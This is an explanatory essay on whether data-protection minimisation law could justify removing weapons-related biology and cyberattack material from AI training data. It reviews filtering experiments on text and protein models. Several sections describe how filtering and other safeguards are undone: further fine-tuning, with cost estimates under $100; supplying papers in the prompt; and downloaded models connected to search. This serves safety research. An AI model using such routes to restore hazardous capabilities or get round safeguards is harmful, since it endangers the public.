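# Data minimisation law and the removal of hazardous knowledge from AI training data

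## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Data minimisation is a rule of privacy law that requires an organisation to handle only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Many privacy statutes contain some version of the rule, and the best known is Article 5(1)(c) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016).

AI developers train language models on text copied from large parts of the public internet. Some of that text contains hazardous knowledge, meaning information that would help someone cause serious harm, such as weapons-related biology or chemistry. Developers can remove much of it before training. The proposal is that data minimisation law could justify or even require this removal. It combines two bodies of argument that address quite different concerns.

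### How training text becomes knowledge

A language model begins as a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which at first encode nothing useful. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text called the pretraining corpus. The model predicts each word or piece of a word from the text before it, and after each round of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct continuation slightly more probable. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the corpus typically mixes web pages, books, academic publications and online discussions, and that the facts in them end up implicit in the parameters. For example, a model that learns to predict virology papers well also stores some virology.

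How well it stores a fact depends heavily on how often the fact turns up. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that models recall frequent facts more reliably than rare ones, and that the pattern appears early in pretraining. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, turned the relationship into a formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the roughly 8,900 references they got back against bibliographic databases. The quality of recall followed

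quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic (a stand-in for how common the topic is in the training data), σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the results. Across the 16 models in the main analysis, P and S together explained 60% of the variation. Recalling a citation is not the same as recalling a laboratory method, so the constants probably would not carry over. Still, the formula shows where a filter would act. It leaves P alone, and with it the model's general capacity, and pushes S towards zero for one subject.

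*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of safeguard. A developer can restrict access to a capability the model has, for instance with software that blocks certain requests. It can try to remove the capability after pretraining. Or it can stop the capability from forming, which a pretraining filter aims to do by finding and removing chosen material from the corpus before training.

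*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage filter for biology. A program first searches every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from about 24,000 biology documents. About 92% of the documents contain too few of these terms to be flagged and stay in the training data. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, then scores the flagged documents, and those above a threshold are removed. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. The strictest version of the filter skips the classifier and removes every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

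In these experiments, the forget domain is the subject on which the filter should lower performance, and the retain domain covers the subjects on which performance should stay the same. Researchers usually test for proxy knowledge, which is harmless in itself but tends to accompany real weapons knowledge, and seldom test for the weapons knowledge itself. Tamper resistance is how much further training it takes to restore the removed capability. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models had low proxy knowledge, high tamper resistance and no measurable loss in unrelated subjects.

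Neither stage of their filter checks whether a document contains information about a person. In data protection law, everything else depends on that check.

### The minimisation rule, word by word

Article 5(1)(c) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary in relation to the purposes ...". Adequacy, relevance and necessity are separate requirements.

Personal data means information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, whom the law calls the data subject. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national supervisory authorities that enforce data protection law. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) give names, pictures and contact details as examples of data that identify someone directly. Other information is also personal data if someone could link it to an individual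 by means reasonably likely to be used. Where a dataset mixes personal and non-personal data, the GDPR applies to the personal data.

"Adequate" means that the data must be enough for the purpose. The ICO, the British supervisory authority, notes that people have a right to complete any data about themselves that are inadequate for the purpose. "Relevant" means that the data must have a real connection to the purpose. "Limited to what is necessary" means, in the ICO's reading, that an organisation should work out the minimum amount of personal data it needs and hold only that amount.

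The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, sets the purposes. Here that is usually the AI developer. Under a related rule, purpose limitation, the controller may collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes. Article 5(2) also requires the controller to be able to demonstrate compliance, so a developer must be able to show that its corpus is not too large.

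The rule's test is the fit between data and purpose, and it does not mention danger. A dangerous document may therefore be necessary for a given purpose even when a harmless one is not.

The European Data Protection Board's draft advice on AI training, issued for consultation in July 2026, describes something much like pretraining filters. Data minimisation does not forbid training on large volumes of data, the Board writes, but a developer should assess before scraping which personal data it can do without. It should filter out categories it does not need, such as bank transactions or location data. It should also avoid whole classes of website, such as social networks used mainly by minors, and remove telephone numbers and other data that software can recognise by their format. European regulators therefore already expect developers to filter their training data, and the proposal would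 apply the same methods to hazardous knowledge.

### Two lines of thought

The idea of governing AI through privacy law is older than the current generation of models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Why data protection legislation offers a powerful tool for regulating AI* traces data protection law to the 1960s and 1970s, when legislators were responding to computers and to the prospect of "thinking machines". Stanford HAI's *Regulating AI Through Data Privacy* (2022) concluded that privacy law could be useful for regulating AI, but argued that California's new statute should be more narrowly tailored.

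In 2023 the AI Now Institute, an American policy research group, made the case for data minimisation specifically. It wrote that broad principles like the GDPR's "have been woefully underenforced". Necessity and proportionality are ambiguous standards, enforcement agencies are overburdened, and companies use the leeway. AI Now found few exceptions, one of them a Swedish decision against using facial recognition to take attendance in schools. It had more hope for newer "bright-line" rules, which ban particular kinds of data collection or use outright, and argued that they "could be a powerful lever" over some of the most concerning AI systems. The proposal to remove hazardous knowledge tends to rely on the broad principles instead, and a duty under Article 5(1)(c) would have to, since that provision contains no bright-line rule on the subject.

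AI Now also had other harms in mind, such as emotion recognition, biometric monitoring at work and targeted advertising. In July 2024 its co-executive director, Amba Kak, again called minimisation rules "essential levers" in her testimony to a US Senate committee, *The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant*. This time the concerns were leaks of personal information and the growing power of large technology companies over the people whose data they hold.

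The second line of thought comes from writers on AI safety. Shay Ben-Moshe's *On excluding dangerous information from training* (2023) proposed that developers leave knowledge useful for cyberattacks and biological weapons out of the training data of the most capable models. The examples come from cybersecurity, which Ben-Moshe knows better than biology: catalogues of specific software vulnerabilities, techniques for exploiting them, and attack tools. The paper argued that a classifier could easily find such text, and that a filter that missed some of it would still be mostly effective because models at the time needed a great deal of text to learn anything. Developers would also have little reason to resist, because most legitimate users never use these capabilities. Ben-Moshe suggested that the measure would be a good first test of regulating training data, but did not name any law that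 might do so.

One commenter objected that a model ignorant of security would write insecure code, which hurried users would then put on the internet. Ben-Moshe replied that defence and attack call for different knowledge. Programmers need to know the common mistakes and how to avoid them, so that material should stay in the training data. Most exploit techniques are of no use to someone writing ordinary software. The reply is plausible for these examples, but it means somebody has to decide which parts of a subject to remove, and Ben-Moshe did not claim to know whether biology can be divided as neatly.

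Ben-Moshe did not expect excluding hazardous information from training data to remove all risk from near-term models, or to do much about superintelligence. A model could still look the information up or work it out, though Ben-Moshe judged in 2023 that both were some way off. Looking it up is no longer a distant prospect. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information once someone put it in the prompt, as a search tool would.

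Data minimisation and the filtering of training data both aim to prevent harm at the source rather than guard information after it has been collected or learned. Kak told the senators that information nobody collects cannot be breached. O'Brien and colleagues started from the hypothesis that an attacker will struggle to extract knowledge that a model never learned. The resemblance is weaker when it comes to who gets hurt, because a breach harms the people in the dataset, while a weapon harms strangers, most of whom appear in no document that the filter would remove.

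### The argument in four premises

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. Removing hazardous text from the pretraining corpus lowers the model's hazardous capability at tolerable cost.
2. Data protection law reaches that text.
3. The text is not relevant or necessary to the purpose of training.
4. A supervisory authority may act on danger to the public and order the text removed.

The first premise is empirical and the other three are legal, but evidence for the first also supports the third. If a developer can remove the hazardous documents and the model still performs as well on everything the developer says it is for, the documents were hardly necessary. This argument works only if the stated purpose excludes the forget domain. A general-purpose model is built for many uses that its developer had not fixed when training it, and a developer who wants such a model to help virologists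 can answer that virology is part of the purpose.

The second premise is the most open to challenge. A method for making a pathogen more transmissible is not information about anyone. The paper that describes it may well include its authors' names and addresses, which are personal data. So the law may apply to the paper but not to the method that makes it dangerous.

The fourth premise is needed because the second and third, even if both hold, don't distinguish hazardous data from harmless data. They would apply equally to unnecessary personal data in a knitting forum and in a virology archive. The law can single out the archive for its danger only if someone with legal power is entitled to count danger to the public as a reason.

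### Permitting, supporting and requiring

People who say that data minimisation "supports" filtering could mean any of three things, and they need different amounts of the argument.

The least ambitious claim is that the law permits developers to filter out hazardous knowledge, and this is hardly in doubt. Data minimisation limits what a controller may keep, and it does not oblige anyone to train on virology. Developers already do this kind of filtering. Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants), and ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

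A stronger claim is that the law gives developers a reason to filter. This requires the second and third premises to hold for at least some documents. Where a hazardous document also contains personal data that the developer does not need, deleting the whole document removes both problems. But this reason is weak, because the developer could instead comply by anonymising the personal data, which the EDPB recommends where feasible. A paper stripped of everything that could identify a person raises no minimisation problem, and a model trained on it would learn just as much about the virus.

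The strongest claim is that the law requires filtering. On this view, a developer who trains on hazardous knowledge breaks the minimisation rule, and an authority could order the material removed because it is dangerous. This claim needs all four premises. It needs the first because an order that crippled the model or failed to make it safer would be hard to defend as proportionate. No published legal work appears to defend this claim.

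Most writing on minimisation and AI is about privacy rather than hazardous knowledge. The EDPS (2025), which supervises the EU's own institutions, lists a single risk under minimisation in its guidance on AI, the indiscriminate collection and storage of personal data. The policy group CIPL (2025), in a survey of privacy laws around the world, says the principle is meant to safeguard individuals' privacy. Computer scientists who study minimisation also define it by need. In *SoK*, Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) define it as collecting only the data strictly necessary for a given task.

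The closest thing to legal support is in *The Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of a training handbook on an EU website. It treats data protection law as one source of safety duties, because Article 25 of the GDPR requires controllers to take account of the risks that their processing creates for people's rights and freedoms. However, it also states that model developers' duties under data protection law do not directly cover harm that arises when people use the technology, which comes close to denying the strongest claim. Yet the chapter describes Article 25 as protecting "natural persons", a wider group than data subjects, and a defence of the fourth premise would probably start from that wording.

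## Filtering experiments on language models

The first premise is that removing hazardous text from the pretraining corpus lowers a model's hazardous capability with tolerable drawbacks. Researchers can test this directly by training two models of the same design from scratch, one on the full corpus and one on a filtered copy, and comparing them. At least six groups have published such comparisons since August 2025, and staff or research fellows of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took part in four of them. The six groups agree that filtering lowers performance on the removed subject, but their estimates of how much further training is needed to restore it differ by a factor of hundreds.

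### What the tests measure

None of the six groups tested whether a model could help someone make a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark of about 1,270 four-option multiple-choice questions. Subject experts wrote the questions to cover knowledge that tends to come before dangerous work, such as which viruses carry genes into cells efficiently. Because this is only proxy knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues could be fairly open about their data and results. However, the benchmark covers only facts, and real misuse might also require a model to interpret images or operate software.

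A model can also beat chance on WMDP-Bio without knowing the biology. Always picking the longest answer gives a score of 46%, where random guessing would give 25%. O'Brien and colleagues showed three language models the answers without the questions, and all three still picked the right answer on 405 questions, about 32% of the total. The researchers dropped those questions and kept the other 868. They also made a second version, with 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the list of answers. Its choice is taken to be the answer it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The model trained with the strictest filter scored 49% on the guessable questions and about 35% on the rest.

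The four later studies rely mainly on loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not trained on. Loss shows differences between small models that would all score near chance on a quiz, but it indicates less directly what a user could obtain from the model.

Two of these studies also removed a different subject. In one, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered out medicine and tried to preserve biology, because they could not afford to train models large enough to show real dangerous capabilities. Medicine is a sensible stand-in because small models learn a measurable amount of it and because it overlaps with biology, much as weapons research overlaps with legitimate virology. But the results may overstate how well filtering would work on hazardous knowledge, because medicine is a very broad domain and, according to the *International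 AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

### How far performance falls

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first stage used 500 billion tokens from about 410 million web documents, and the final stage used 50 billion tokens from data with more scientific and instructional text. The strict filter, which uses only the blocklist, removed 8.42% of the documents in the first stage and 9.36% in the final one. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered models did not get less training.

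| Filter | Biology questions, guessable ones dropped | Biology questions, answers hidden | MMLU | LAMBADA | Mean of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 47.08% | 56.05% |
| Blocklist only, both stages | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 47.29% | 55.53% |
| Blocklist only, then blocklist and classifier | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 54.05% | 57.88% |
| Blocklist and classifier, both stages | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% | 51.81% | 57.37% |

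MMLU covers 57 academic and professional subjects, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The other two general tests cover common sense.

The filtered models performed at about chance when the answer choices were hidden. When the choices were shown, they scored nine or ten points above chance, which may reflect leftover knowledge or better guessing. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filter had merely deprived the models of practice with multiple-choice questions. They trained one filtered and one unfiltered model on about 99,000 such questions, and both gained roughly two points on the biology test. The gap between them stayed the same, so missing knowledge is the better explanation for the filtered models' lower scores.

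The general benchmark scores are hard to interpret. MMLU fell by 1.7 points under the strict filter, but it includes virology and other biology, so part of that fall may be an intended effect of the filtering. LAMBADA rose by seven points under one of the filters, and there is no obvious reason why removing virology should help a model guess the last word of a story. Swings of that size suggest that these benchmarks could not detect a small loss of general ability. The finding that filtering did no measurable harm is therefore good evidence against a large loss, but only weak evidence against a small one. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks do not cover.

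The direct cost of filtering was small, at most 0.83% of the computation used for training.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, reported that a filter cut a model's accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, and described this as a 33% reduction. The second figure looks too large until one subtracts what guessing would achieve. With four answers to choose from, a model that knows nothing scores 25%, so only the part above 25% counts as knowledge:

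share of knowledge kept = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

Filtering removed about 33% of the model's advantage over guessing. This is a fair way to score a multiple-choice test, but the unfiltered model scored only slightly above guessing, so the calculation divides one small number by another. Each accuracy has a stated margin of 0.4 points, and within those margins the reduction could be anywhere from 25% to 41%. By the same formula, O'Brien and colleagues' filters removed between 42% and 50% of the advantage in the first three comparisons of filtered and unfiltered models' visible-answer scores above, and all or nearly all of it when the answers were hidden.

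At their chosen filter setting, Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in performance on chemistry and biology questions, on MMLU as a whole, or in predicting prose and computer code. In mathematics, filtering hurt performance at some settings and helped at others, which again suggests that the measurement is too imprecise to measure small effects reliably. They describe the model only as medium-sized.

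### Documents or tokens

Both of those filters keep or discard whole documents. When a long, harmless page contains one dangerous paragraph, such a filter either discards the harmless text or leaves the dangerous paragraph in the training data. Leaving it in is risky because a model can apparently learn from short fragments. Rathi and Radford point to an early example in OpenAI's GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which picked up some basic French from occasional phrases in English documents.

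Token filtering is an alternative to removing whole documents. A classifier marks the medical words and phrases within each document. In the milder version, the model still reads the marked passages but does not learn to predict them. The stricter version replaces them with a blank symbol. For the same drop in medical performance, token filtering reduced biology performance less than document filtering did.

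Rathi and Radford's 30-fold and 7,000-fold slowdowns come from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They compare the computation used by a filtered model with the computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. The unfiltered model would need about one thirtieth as much computation as a model trained with document filtering, and about one seven-thousandth as much as one trained with the stricter form of token filtering. Because loss falls slowly as computation grows, a moderate gap in loss corresponds to a very large difference in computation, so the 7,000-fold figure does not mean that the filtered model is 7,000 times worse at medicine.

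On two sets of medical examination questions, the filtered models scored around chance. Another AI model judged the token-filtered models' answers to everyday health questions far less correct than the unfiltered model's (ten times less according to the paper's text, up to twenty times according to one caption). Some answers were fluent but wrong, such as a claim that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. Performance in biology fell slightly, and performance outside biology and medicine did not noticeably change.

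*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), a later study, suggests that the harm to neighbouring subjects can be larger. It also removed medicine, discarding the most medical documents until 20% of the corpus was gone. It scored each model on how improbable the model rated the correct answers to test questions, so a higher score is worse. In the largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, document filtering raised the score by 1.27 for medicine, 0.44 for biology and 0.03 for general subjects. Token filtering raised it by 3.04, 1.01 and 0.12. With both methods, the increase for biology was about a third of that for medicine. Damage of this size is serious for a developer whose stated purposes include biology.

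How much knowledge a filter removes also depends on how much the filtered subject overlaps with the remaining data. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained small models on children's stories sorted into 48 topics, withholding some topics. A model that had never trained on stories about deadlines still predicted them as well as an unfiltered model 65% of the way through training. Stories about deadlines mostly use the same language as other stories, so the model could learn most of what it needed from those. Nobody knows how much weapons-related biology a model could similarly piece together from ordinary biology. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless data that passes a filter.

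### Errors in the filter

Any filter depends on a classifier that can recognise hazardous text, and Chen and colleagues found that a classifier can do well in testing and then fail in use. They had no labelled examples, so they asked language models to write harmful and harmless documents and tested six kinds of classifier on them. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large language model given written instructions on what counts as harmful. It scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines how much harmful text a classifier catches with how often it is right. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94.

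The large model was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues scanned everything with the small one and, in one version, added the large one as a second check. The version with the second check slightly increased the trained model's knowledge of weapons. The small classifier alone worked better. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the test documents, which language models had written. They also suggest that harm is too subtle to define in a short set of instructions, but that a classifier can learn to recognise it from examples.

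Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to filter out the Spanish. The benefit of filtering shrank quickly once even a few Spanish stories slipped through. Rathi and Radford found much the same when they deliberately mislabelled some of their medical text, with the first few errors reducing the benefit most.

This counts against Ben-Moshe's 2023 expectation that a filter with some gaps would still be mostly effective. Developers can compensate by filtering more aggressively, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Their blocklist caught 98% of the proxy documents in a test set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were proxy documents. Shilov and colleagues cite this as a reason to look beyond filtering. O'Brien and colleagues consider building better classifiers a tractable engineering problem. They may be right,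 since their own second-stage classifier roughly halved the amount of text removed from the final stage, but Chen and colleagues' experience suggests that solving the problem will require realistic test data.

Shilov and colleagues and Roland and colleagues instead propose training on all the text but steering what the model learns from hazardous text into a separate set of parameters, which the developer can then delete. Even if the labels are incomplete, some of what the model learns from unlabelled hazardous text still ends up in those parameters. When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of their data, their method isolated the dangerous subjects much better than filtering did. This was a harsh test for filtering, because the filter had to treat all the unlabelled text as harmless, and a classifier that misses only 2% of the hazardous documents would do much better. Still,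 these results mean that removing text from the corpus is not always the best way to remove a capability.

The separate parameters are also commercially attractive because a developer could keep the virology part switched on for a vetted laboratory and off for everyone else. Filtering would require a separate training run for each version, which Anthropic says would be prohibitively expensive for the largest models. Anthropic has not used the new method in any of its products.

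### Larger models

The experiments used models much smaller than the best current ones. O'Brien and colleagues' models were not especially knowledgeable even for their size. Their unfiltered model scored 43% on the harder biology questions, while Llama 3.1 8B, an open model of similar size from Meta, scored 65%. The experiments do not show whether filtering would still work on a model that learns more from less data.

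The trends so far are encouraging. Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew. Roland and colleagues found the same for virology in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, while the gap on the subjects they wanted to keep stayed small.

However, filtered models can become more dangerous as they grow, even while falling further behind unfiltered models of the same size. Roland and colleagues note that their larger filtered models were still better at the removed subjects than their smaller ones. The potential for harm depends on what a model can do, regardless of how much more an unfiltered version could do. The trend therefore shows that filtering removes a growing share of what a model would otherwise have learned, but it doesn't show whether what remains will stay below a dangerous level.

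Rathi and Radford also say the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that slip past the filter. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters, which none of the six studies ran.

Developers of larger models do filter their training data, but they publish little about it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* criticises the documents released with models for often omitting how much data the developer removed and how much computation the filtering took. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is fairly typical. The model's developers removed sexual content, sensitive personal information and "categories of personal data that were unnecessary for the training objective". They left filters for particular harms to future work, and the report's account of the filtering gives no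 before-and-after scores.

### How long the ignorance lasts

Some developers publish their models' parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download a model and train it further. The protection gained by removing a capability then depends on how hard the capability is to restore. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier safeguards that developers had added after pretraining and found that at most a few hundred steps of further training could consistently undo them.

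The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained did far better. They were still resistant after 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of biology text, the longest such test the researchers could find in the literature. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles did not restore the hazardous knowledge either. This matters because companies often adapt models for harmless purposes. Training on the same articles quickly disabled circuit breaking, the main alternative safeguard, which disrupts a finished model's internal processing of unwanted subjects.

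O'Brien and colleagues do not claim that this is enough. The whole test took about 17 hours on two processors, and someone able to run the first hundred steps could probably run the rest. They expect good training data to be the main obstacle, because the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to produce. But they say nobody yet understands how much effort it would take to compile a genuinely dangerous dataset, or how well one would work.

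Estimates of how much text it takes to undo filtering vary widely. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia with biology filtered out. It then took between 85 and 92 million tokens of biology text, depending on the filter, for the model to match an unfiltered one. For Glarou and Jaggi's largest document-filtered model, 100,000 tokens of medical articles, roughly the length of a novel, were enough.

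The results probably differ because the groups defined recovery differently. Shilov and colleagues' unfiltered model had trained on the same kind of encyclopaedia articles used in the test, so catching up with it meant learning a lot of biology. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, and the test was to predict medical research articles. A little training on such articles would teach any model their style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues set a harder target by requiring correct answers to questions. Their result is the most relevant to misuse, but the low figures suggest that tamper resistance depends heavily on the test.

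Filtering's advantage over other safeguards varies between studies. O'Brien and colleagues put it at more than a factor of ten. Three of the later studies compared filtering with RMU, a method meant to randomise a finished model's internal representations of a subject. Shilov and colleagues found that filtering took about seven times as many tokens to reverse as RMU. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, document filtering took only 1.5 times as many, and the stricter form of token filtering took 13 times as many. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports that further training on the withheld sequences closed the gap entirely.

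Glarou and Jaggi tried to make recovery harder by using some of the removed documents as negative examples. At regular intervals during pretraining, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting medical text. Recovery in the largest model then took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with document filtering alone. That is still only 0.01% of what the model trained on. Performance on biology questions fell somewhat further, and general performance changed little. The method also requires the developer to keep and process text that a filter would discard.

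O'Brien and colleagues tried a similar idea with less success. They used a language model to fill biology papers with errors, then mixed the altered papers into the training data. This often raised scores on the biology tests. They suspect that the false papers made the trained model familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Whether filtered models can learn to refuse

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and filtering may make this harder. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which models trained on data filtered for toxic and otherwise harmful text were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. The studies suggested that a model may need to have seen harmful material to recognise and reject it.

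O'Brien and colleagues ran their own tests on models from one of those studies. Filtering made the models only slightly harder to corrupt by further training, and noticeably easier to corrupt by putting examples of bad behaviour in the prompt. Their explanation is that filtering works on knowledge but not on propensities. A fact about a virus is precise and appears in few documents, so removing those documents removes the fact. Rudeness, or a willingness to comply with a harmful request, does not depend on any particular fact, and a model can pick it up from almost any text. This fits the results so far, although the models tested had only 1.7 billion parameters.

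Rathi and Radford filtered medical content from models' training data, then trained the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The models with the stricter token filtering refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions. But the document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

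They think the token-filtered models learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is all that a blanket refusal requires. The same models struggled to tell one branch of medicine from another. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse all questions about virology, but would have trouble training it to discuss vaccines while declining to discuss how viruses spread. The worry about refusals remains for document filtering, which O'Brien and colleagues and Chen and colleagues used, and neither group tested it on their own models.

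### Facts supplied in the prompt

Filtering limits the knowledge a model retains from training, but the model can still use information in its prompt. It learns to use the earlier part of a text by training on every subject in the corpus, so removing virology papers leaves that skill intact. If a user pastes a virology paper into the prompt, the model can draw on it as it would on any other text.

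O'Brien and colleagues tested their models with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. They designed the questions to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. When the abstract was in the prompt, the filtered models did well. Models with circuit breaking did not, because circuit breaking interferes with how a model processes biology text, whatever its source. The two safeguards therefore complement each other, but none of the models withstood an attack that combined further training with an abstract in the prompt.

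This limit matters more now that models increasingly work as agents, which search the web and use other software to complete tasks. An agent can fetch the missing paper without the user having to find it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that such tools limit what any safeguard applied during training can guarantee.

O'Brien and colleagues offer the reassurance that a model adds little when information is easy to search for, because a person could find it without the model. This is reasonable for a single fact. It is less convincing for an agent that can read and combine hundreds of papers, because much of the difficulty for a novice is knowing which papers matter and what they imply.

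However, the experiment probably overstates how well a filtered agent would cope, because the prompt included an abstract that answered the question. A real agent would have to decide what to look for, judge whether a source was reliable, and fill in what its author assumed readers knew. A model without the background knowledge might do all of this badly, but none of the six studies tested that.

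A company that runs a model on its own computers can block certain sources from the model's search tool or, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive research. Rathi and Radford add that a filtered model would have to reason at length about an unfamiliar subject, which would give monitoring software more to detect. Neither safeguard helps once someone has downloaded the model and connected it to their own search engine.

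## Filtering virus sequences and cyberattack material

Developers also train models on the protein and genetic sequences of viruses, and on computer code that includes ways of breaking into systems. Virus sequences are easy to filter out, because public databases record which organism each one comes from. Attack techniques are much harder to filter out, because they are difficult to tell apart from ordinary programming.

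### Protein models trained without viruses

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model trains on millions of these strings by predicting letters that the developer has hidden. It learns patterns that help researchers estimate, for example, whether a mutation would damage a protein. These patterns are useful for designing drugs and vaccines, but they could also help someone design a more dangerous virus.

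In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Aaron Maiwald and colleagues trained 23 models from scratch. The models follow the design of ESM-2, a popular family of protein models, and come in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Some were trained on the full set of about 49.5 million sequences, and the rest on a filtered version. Each filter in the table removes everything that the filters below it remove.

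| What the filter removes | Sequences removed | Share of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| All viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

The forget domain was viral proteins and the retain domain was all other proteins. Besides measuring loss, Maiwald and colleagues tested whether the models could predict the effects of mutations. The model gives each mutation the score

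score = log p(new amino acid) − log p(original amino acid)

where p is the probability the model assigns to an amino acid at that position. The researchers then compared the model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements. A rank correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship.

In the largest models, removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the average correlation on viral proteins by 0.124. The effect grew with model size. Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the correlation on viral proteins by 0.196 in the unfiltered models but only 0.071 in the filtered ones. On other proteins, the gains were 0.232 and 0.231. Filtering did not materially change loss on non-viral proteins at any size. A third test measured how well the models predicted which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. The largest filtered model did 2.8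 percentage points worse on viral proteins and 0.6 points better on the rest.

This separation is much cleaner than the one the medical filters achieved on text, where the damage to biology was about a third of the damage to medicine. These models apparently learn little from viral proteins that helps them with other proteins.

However, the decline varied widely between viruses. The correlation for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, fell by 0.342 across six sets of measurements, which accounts for just over half of the total decline across all 31 viral sets. For the family that includes influenza, it fell by only 0.018. The unfiltered models also predicted retroviruses best, so they had more to lose from filtering. ESM-2 models are relatively poor at viral proteins, so a better-designed model might lose more. For now, the experiment is weak evidence that filtering reduces what a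 model can do with influenza.

A narrow filter achieved much of the effect of a broad one. In a model with 650 million parameters, removing only the virus families that infect humans raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102, while removing 42 times as many sequences raised it by 0.161. This would matter to an authority that had to justify how much material a developer should give up, although the broader filters' advantage grew with model size.

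Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance. They also note that nobody has a way to translate a lower correlation into a lower risk of harm.

### The price of undoing a filter

To see how long the effect lasts, Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered models further on the viral sequences they had withheld. Performance on viral proteins recovered almost entirely. They estimated the cost of the necessary computation as

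cost = C ÷ (0.34 × 989 × 10¹² × 3,600) × $4

where C is the number of arithmetic operations. An H100, a processor widely used for AI, can perform up to 989 × 10¹² operations a second. The formula assumes that training achieves 34% of that rate and that the processor rents for $4 an hour. The largest model needed between 14 × 10¹⁸ and 24 × 10¹⁸ operations to match the unfiltered model's loss on viral proteins, which comes to 12 to 20 hours and about $47 to $79. By the same formula, restoring its ability to predict mutations would cost only about $16 to $23.

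An attacker would need to spend almost nothing on data, because most of the relevant sequences are public. An order to remove viral sequences from one developer's corpus would leave them in the databases they came from. The sequences also contain no personal data, as noted in the paper's ethics statement, so data protection law, which covers human genetic data, does not apply to them.

Even harmless data restored some of the lost ability. Training the largest filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of its original gap in predicting viral mutations, and 33% on a separate group of viral measurements. An unfiltered model given the same training also improved and stayed ahead. Still, the filtering was less durable than in O'Brien and colleagues' work on text, where further training on encyclopaedia articles did not restore the removed knowledge.

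Maiwald and colleagues also estimated that undoing O'Brien and colleagues' text filter would cost less than $100. The 17 hours on two processors covered four training runs, so a single run took close to 10 processor-hours, which would cost about $50 at $5 per processor-hour.

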